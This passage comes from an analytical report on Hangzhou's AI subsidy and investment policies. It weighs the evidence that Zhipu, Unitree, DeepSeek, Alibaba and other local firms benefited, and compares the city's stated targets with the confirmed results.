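### Whether the city only carries out provincial policy

Hangzhou issued its 2024 Measures ten months before the province issued the Provincial Measures, so the city could not have been applying that provincial policy. Wenzhou, by contrast, applied provincial policy with its vouchers. Hangzhou's text doesn't cite any provincial document as its basis, and five of its first six clauses have close counterparts in the Provincial Measures.

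| Subject | Hangzhou, July 2024 | Zhejiang, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing vouchers | up to 30% or 20%; normal cap of 8 million yuan | up to 30% or 10%; cap of 8 million yuan |
| Interest on loans for computing centres | up to 1.5 percentage points; cap of 10 million yuan a year | up to half the benchmark lending rate; cap of 10 million yuan a year |
| Model filing | up to 500,000 yuan, based on testing and related costs | unspecified local support, based on the same costs |
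| Open-source communities | publishing models, offering model services, building agents | the same activities |
| AI competitions | winners can apply for talent status | the same |

The voucher cap of 8 million yuan is the strongest evidence of a link between the two policies, because two governments are less likely to choose that figure separately than 10 million. The lists of open-source activities are also nearly identical. Provincial officials probably drew on Hangzhou's text, or both governments drew on an older one.

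National policy may be one common source. The 2024 Measures already used the national slogan "AI+" (人工智能+). The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) calls for faster use of AI in almost every industry and stresses open-source AI, but it came out a year after the 2024 Measures, so it could not have shaped them.

The talent criteria are weaker evidence that the city came first. The Provincial Measures list the same four criteria as the 2025 Draft, in the same order, from pay to experience with large training clusters, but add thresholds. Someone who earns more than 1 million yuan a year and has over five years of research experience can qualify directly as a provincial "leading talent", and someone with 500,000 yuan and three years can qualify as a "young talent".

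Hangzhou published its list about a month earlier, but officials at both levels must have been drafting at the same time, and either government could have shown the other an unpublished version. The 2025 Draft opens by saying that the province and city are developing AI "as one" (省市一体), which makes joint drafting plausible. Similar wording can show that the two governments shared material, but not who first had the idea, made the decision or paid.

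The grant amounts are better evidence of the city's independence. Hangzhou's maximum grant of 50 million yuan for training a foundation model has no direct equivalent in the Provincial Measures and is five times the province's maximum for a major research project. It also exceeds the 30 million yuan that the province, cities and counties can jointly give a project led by a provincial research consortium. The city had much less freedom over large computing centres, because the province could block a project's registration.

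## Which firms benefited, and what the evidence shows

The clearest case of public money from Hangzhou going to an AI developer is Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models in which two Hangzhou state investors bought shares in March 2025. The evidence is weaker for Hangzhou's own best-known firms. Unitree's accounts show government grants but not how much came from the city, and no payment to DeepSeek or Alibaba under the city's AI measures has been confirmed.

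Many claims that a firm benefited rest only on its address. Others rest on a mention in a policy document, which shows that officials consider the firm important, but officials tend to name firms that have already succeeded. When officials or the press credit government support for a firm's success, the evidence is stronger if they give an amount, a date or the name of a scheme. Only a prospectus, an investment record or a list of subsidy winners shows that a firm received money. The firms that received the city's computing vouchers have not been confirmed.

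The table applies this to Zhipu, Alibaba and the "six little dragons", the press's name for six Hangzhou start-ups. The six are DeepSeek, Unitree, Deep Robotics (four-legged robots), BrainCo (devices that read brain signals), ManyCore (3D design software) and Game Science (video games).

| Firm | Strongest evidence of support from Hangzhou | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | City and district investors bought shares | part of a round of over 1 billion yuan |
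| Unitree | Government grants in its accounts; a joint venture with a city-owned company | city's share of the grants unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | Officials named Qwen and ModelScope in the 2025 Draft; local schemes pay for its services | unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | Officials named it in the 2025 Draft; a press claim of state support | unconfirmed |
| Deep Robotics | Officials named it in a robot plan; the same press claim | unconfirmed |
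| BrainCo, ManyCore, Game Science | The mayor praised them; the same press claim | unconfirmed |

### The city's funds and the Zhipu stake

Hangzhou invests in companies mainly through a group of funds it calls "3+N". The "3" are large parent funds for technology start-ups, industrial innovation and acquisitions. The "N" are smaller funds whose managers choose the companies. The parent funds finance them together with private investors and banks. In his annual work report, *政府工作报告* (2025), Mayor Yao Gaoyan put the group's size at 253.9 billion yuan and set a target of 300 billion for 2025. These figures measure the funds' size across all industries, not the amount they have invested. Yao also reported that 93.8% of the industry funds' investment went to private-sector projects.

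A fund that buys shares can profit if the company succeeds and lose its money if the company fails, while a grant earns the city nothing directly. A Beijing robot-industry fund paid 185.7 million yuan for Unitree shares in August 2024 and June 2025, according to Unitree's May 2026 prospectus. Unitree later priced its stock market listing at 150.80 yuan a share, according to *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026). At that price, the fund's 13.9 million shares were worth about 2.1 billion yuan, more than eleven times what it had paid.

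That risk makes managers of public funds cautious, since they may have to answer for losing state money. The 2025 Draft proposed a system for excusing losses made in good faith, and a new fund called Runmiao ("nurturing seedlings") to invest directly in local AI start-ups. In May 2025 Yao was still promising to speed up the fund's creation, so it came too late for the start-ups that were already famous.

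The main city investor in Zhipu was the Hangzhou City Investment Industry Fund, which was founded in June 2023 and has registered capital of 10 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025). The other was Shangcheng Capital, from Shangcheng district. The Standard's *Alibaba Backed Zhipu raises 1 billion yuan as DeepSeek heats up AI* reported that Hangzhou's government controls both. Zhipu disclosed that the round raised over 1 billion yuan, but not how much each investor contributed. It planned to spend the money on its GLM foundation model, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Raises 1 Billion Yuan* (2025).

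Hangzhou was competing with other cities for Zhipu. Later that month a state-owned group from Zhuhai, in southern China, put another 500 million yuan into the company, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports that Chengdu's high-tech zone also invested in March and that Shanghai followed in July. Because several other cities held stakes, Hangzhou had little reason to expect Zhipu to move its main operations there.

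Shangcheng district's investment company, Shangcheng Capital, bought into Zhipu in March 2025, and the district's 2026 discount scheme for AI coding tools covers Zhipu's products. If Shangcheng Capital kept its shares, the district is now subsidising customers of a company it partly owns. That would give officials a reason to favour Zhipu's tools over a competitor's, though it doesn't mean the tools are a bad choice.

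Hangzhou Financial Investment Group, another city-owned investor, also put money into AI. In 2024 one of its funds invested in a supplier of Chinese-made computing infrastructure, according to Zheng's *Zhejiang Daily* feature. The feature is promotional and doesn't name the supplier or give the amount. It also reports that the group arranges for its subsidiaries to become customers of the companies it backs, a kind of help that doesn't appear in any subsidy list.

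### Unitree

Unitree is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its finances before listing in Shanghai. Wang Xingxing founded the company in August 2016 with a registered capital of 100,000 yuan, seven years before the first of the city's three AI documents. Unitree's revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.7 billion in 2025 (张, 2026, *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*). It lost 11 million yuan in 2023 and made a profit of 278 million in 2025.

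Investors put about 1.58 billion yuan into Unitree in three rounds between January 2024 and June 2025. The largest single investment was 248 million yuan, from a company belonging to Meituan, the food delivery firm. Tencent and a China Mobile fund each invested 80 million yuan in the last round. No investor in these rounds is recognisably a Hangzhou government fund. Several have "Hangzhou" in their registered names, including one that invested 155 million yuan, but where a fund is registered doesn't show whose money it manages. The city may own a small stake indirectly, through one of the "N" funds.

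The prospectus lists 3.09 million yuan of deferred government grants at the end of 2024 and 11.89 million at the end of 2025. These are grants the company has received but not yet counted as income. The 2025 balance equals 0.7% of that year's revenue and may include national, provincial and district money as well as the city's.

That balance excludes grants Unitree had already counted as income, but its profit figures give a rough upper limit for them. Chinese companies report profit both with and without one-off items, which normally include most government grants. In 2024 the difference was 17 million yuan, or 4.3% of Unitree's revenue, and part of it came from returns on financial products. One-off grants from all levels of government were therefore probably below 17 million yuan that year. This estimate excludes subsidies that count as a regular part of business, such as some tax refunds.

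Public bodies also buy Unitree's products. At the end of 2025, Hangzhou's fire and rescue service owed Unitree 2.5 million yuan, the company's third-largest unpaid bill. Such orders can help a young company more than a grant because they also give it a customer it can mention to other buyers. But Unitree depended little on local buyers. It earned 56% of its main business revenue abroad in 2023 and 2024, and 44% in 2025.

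The city's most direct link with Unitree is a company the two set up in May 2025 to test robots in real workplaces. The city-owned Hangzhou Data Group holds 36%. A Unitree subsidiary holds 10% and committed 10 million yuan for its stake, about half of which Unitree had apparently paid by the end of the year. The venture may bring Unitree data and customers, but the payment recorded so far went from Unitree to the venture.

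In August 2026 Unitree (宇树科技, 2026) offered 40.4 million new shares, worth about 6.1 billion yuan at the listing price. That is more than six times the four-year budget of the city's voucher programme.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

In the 2025 Draft, city officials chose DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models as the basis for new open-source tools, and Alibaba's ModelScope as the community where developers would share them. These products already existed and were already popular. The draft doesn't record any payment to either company.

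Yao's work report comes closer to giving the city credit, because it mentions the increase in the voucher budget and the rapid development of DeepSeek and Qwen in the same sentence. Yao didn't claim that the vouchers paid for the models, though a reader could easily infer it.

In the press report *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding*, Zhang (2025) makes the stronger claim that Hangzhou's state capital had supported all six little dragons before it invested in Zhipu. Zhang gives no amounts or dates for that support, and also calls Zhipu the first investment by Hangzhou state capital in large AI models. Both claims can be true only if DeepSeek's support took a form other than investment, such as premises or help with recruitment.

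DeepSeek had little need for the voucher. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that was run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and had built its own computing clusters. A firm that uses its parent's machines pays little or no rent for the city to refund. DeepSeek could have applied for the awards for model filing and open-source work in the 2024 Measures, but together those come to at most 1.5 million yuan. The grant of up to 50 million yuan for a leading foundation model came with the 2025 Plan, months after its R1 model made DeepSeek famous.

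Alibaba probably gains more from selling services to subsidised firms than from applying for support itself. When the city or a district pays for a firm's computing, the money goes to the cloud provider. Binjiang's cloud credits and the city talent centre's token cards, for instance, both pay for Alibaba services. These sums are tiny compared with Alibaba's own spending plans. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about 500 times the city's voucher budget for the same length of time.

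### What the dates rule out

The 2024 Measures took effect on 19 August 2024. By then all six little dragons were in business and several had already released their best-known products, so the Measures' subsidies can't have caused the firms' founding or those releases.

| Firm | Founded | Best-known product | Timing against the 2024 Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1999 | first Qwen models, 2023 | the year before |
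| Game Science | 2014 | *Black Myth: Wukong*, 20 August 2024 | one day after |
| Unitree | 2016 | H1 robot, August 2023; G1 robot, May 2024 | a year and three months before |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | R1 model, January 2025 | five months after |

ManyCore (2011), BrainCo (2015) and Deep Robotics (2017) were also founded before all three AI documents were issued. Game Science is an extreme case because its hit game had been in development for years and came out the day after the measures took effect.

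The 2023 Document is harder to rule out because it was in force while DeepSeek was developing its models and Unitree was preparing the G1. But its reported voucher budget was only 50 million yuan.

Given the dates, policy could still have helped firms grow later. Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, the year the city released its third AI document, and some of the extra demand may have come from public interest in AI that the government encouraged. The city's plan for humanoid robots, *杭州市人形机器人产业发展规划（2024—2029年）*, proposed a robot fund of 10 billion yuan, starting with at least 2 billion. But the same plan credits Unitree with over 60% of the world market for four-legged robots, so officials were backing an industry in which Hangzhou already had a leader. Whether the fund invested in Unitree is unconfirmed.

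### Competing explanations for Hangzhou's success

Yao gave government a prominent place in his explanation, attributing Hangzhou's advantage to official attention to innovation, committed companies, skilled people, public enthusiasm and market support. He also promoted the city's rule for dealing with companies, "no disturbance without cause, a response to every request" (无事不扰、有求必应). Zheng's feature likewise credits the city's patience over many years.

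The case for this view is reasonable but rests mostly on general policy. Yao reported that the city cut costs for businesses by 66 billion yuan in 2024, 264 times the annual voucher budget, and that 401,000 university students and graduates under 35 moved there. A start-up that can hire easily and is rarely inspected may benefit more than one that wins a grant. This kind of help is also hard to measure, because there is no record of the inspections a firm avoided. The 66 billion yuan is the city's own figure and probably includes tax cuts made by the national government.

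Unitree's managers gave investors a different explanation before the listing. Wang Xingxing stressed the company's early choice of electric motors and its in-house development of key parts, and finance director Wang Feng attributed falling costs to better production and purchasing. An investor who had examined the company early on told 张 that careful research spending and profitable four-legged robots had given it a foundation before sales of humanoid robots took off in 2025. Managers have a reason to credit themselves when they are selling shares, but the accounts support them. The company's operations brought in 670 million yuan of cash in 2025, over 50 times its balance of deferred grants.

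Zhejiang University also has a strong claim to credit. Liang studied there, and Zhu Qiuguo, who founded Deep Robotics, teaches there. The city's robot plan lists the university alongside Unitree among the local organisations able to develop humanoid robots. The university's role shows the value of decades of spending on education and research, most of it unrelated to the city's AI measures. Because the university is a public institution, its role isn't an argument for private enterprise over the state.

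On this evidence, private money and the founders' own technical choices explain more of the famous firms' success than the AI measures do. The city's wider contribution, through talent, universities and limited government interference, is plausible but unmeasured. The measures may have mattered more to small, little-known firms. A voucher worth a few hundred thousand yuan could determine whether a ten-person company trains a model at all, but it would equal only a few hours of Unitree's revenue.

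Comparing Hangzhou with other cities would test the effect of its support better than studying its successful firms. Shanghai offers larger combined computing subsidies, while Wenzhou, which is under the same provincial rules as Hangzhou, offers much smaller ones. If vouchers made a large difference, similar firms should grow faster where the vouchers are worth more. A study would also need to include companies that failed despite receiving support, which are missing from a list of six successes.

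### Results against the 2025 targets

Whether Hangzhou met its main AI targets for the end of 2025 is unconfirmed. The available figures show where the city started and what it planned next:

| | Starting point | Target for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 25 EFLOPS | 50 EFLOPS | unconfirmed |
| AI firms | more than 500 in 2024 | more than 700 | unconfirmed |
| Revenue of the core AI industry | unconfirmed | more than 390 billion yuan | unconfirmed |
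| "3+N" funds, all industries | 253.9 billion yuan | 300 billion yuan | unconfirmed |

The figure of 500 firms comes from an industry report cited by Xinhua, which also said they earned more than 70% of the profits of all AI companies in Zhejiang. It may not be comparable with the target of 700, which in the 2025 Draft covered only larger firms. If the 500 included smaller companies, the city was further from the target than the table suggests.

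The best clue to the city's computing capacity is the 2026 target of more than 70 EFLOPS reported in *Hangzhou*. Reaching 70 would be a 40% increase if the city already had 50 EFLOPS, or 75% if it had only 40. Officials could have chosen 70 in either case, so the new target doesn't show that they met the old one.

The revenue target depends very little on the start-ups. Unitree's revenue of 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 was about 0.4% of the 390 billion yuan target. Hangzhou could have missed the target even if its little dragons had done very well, or met it without them if Alibaba and other large companies had grown fast enough.

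The amount the city has paid out of the voucher budget is also unconfirmed. In May 2025 Yao promised to extend the 250 million yuan to more firms without increasing it, which could mean that money was left over or that too few companies were getting it. Even if the city spent the full amount, some of it would have gone to firms for computing they would have rented anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would need a list of recipients and a comparable group of rejected applicants.
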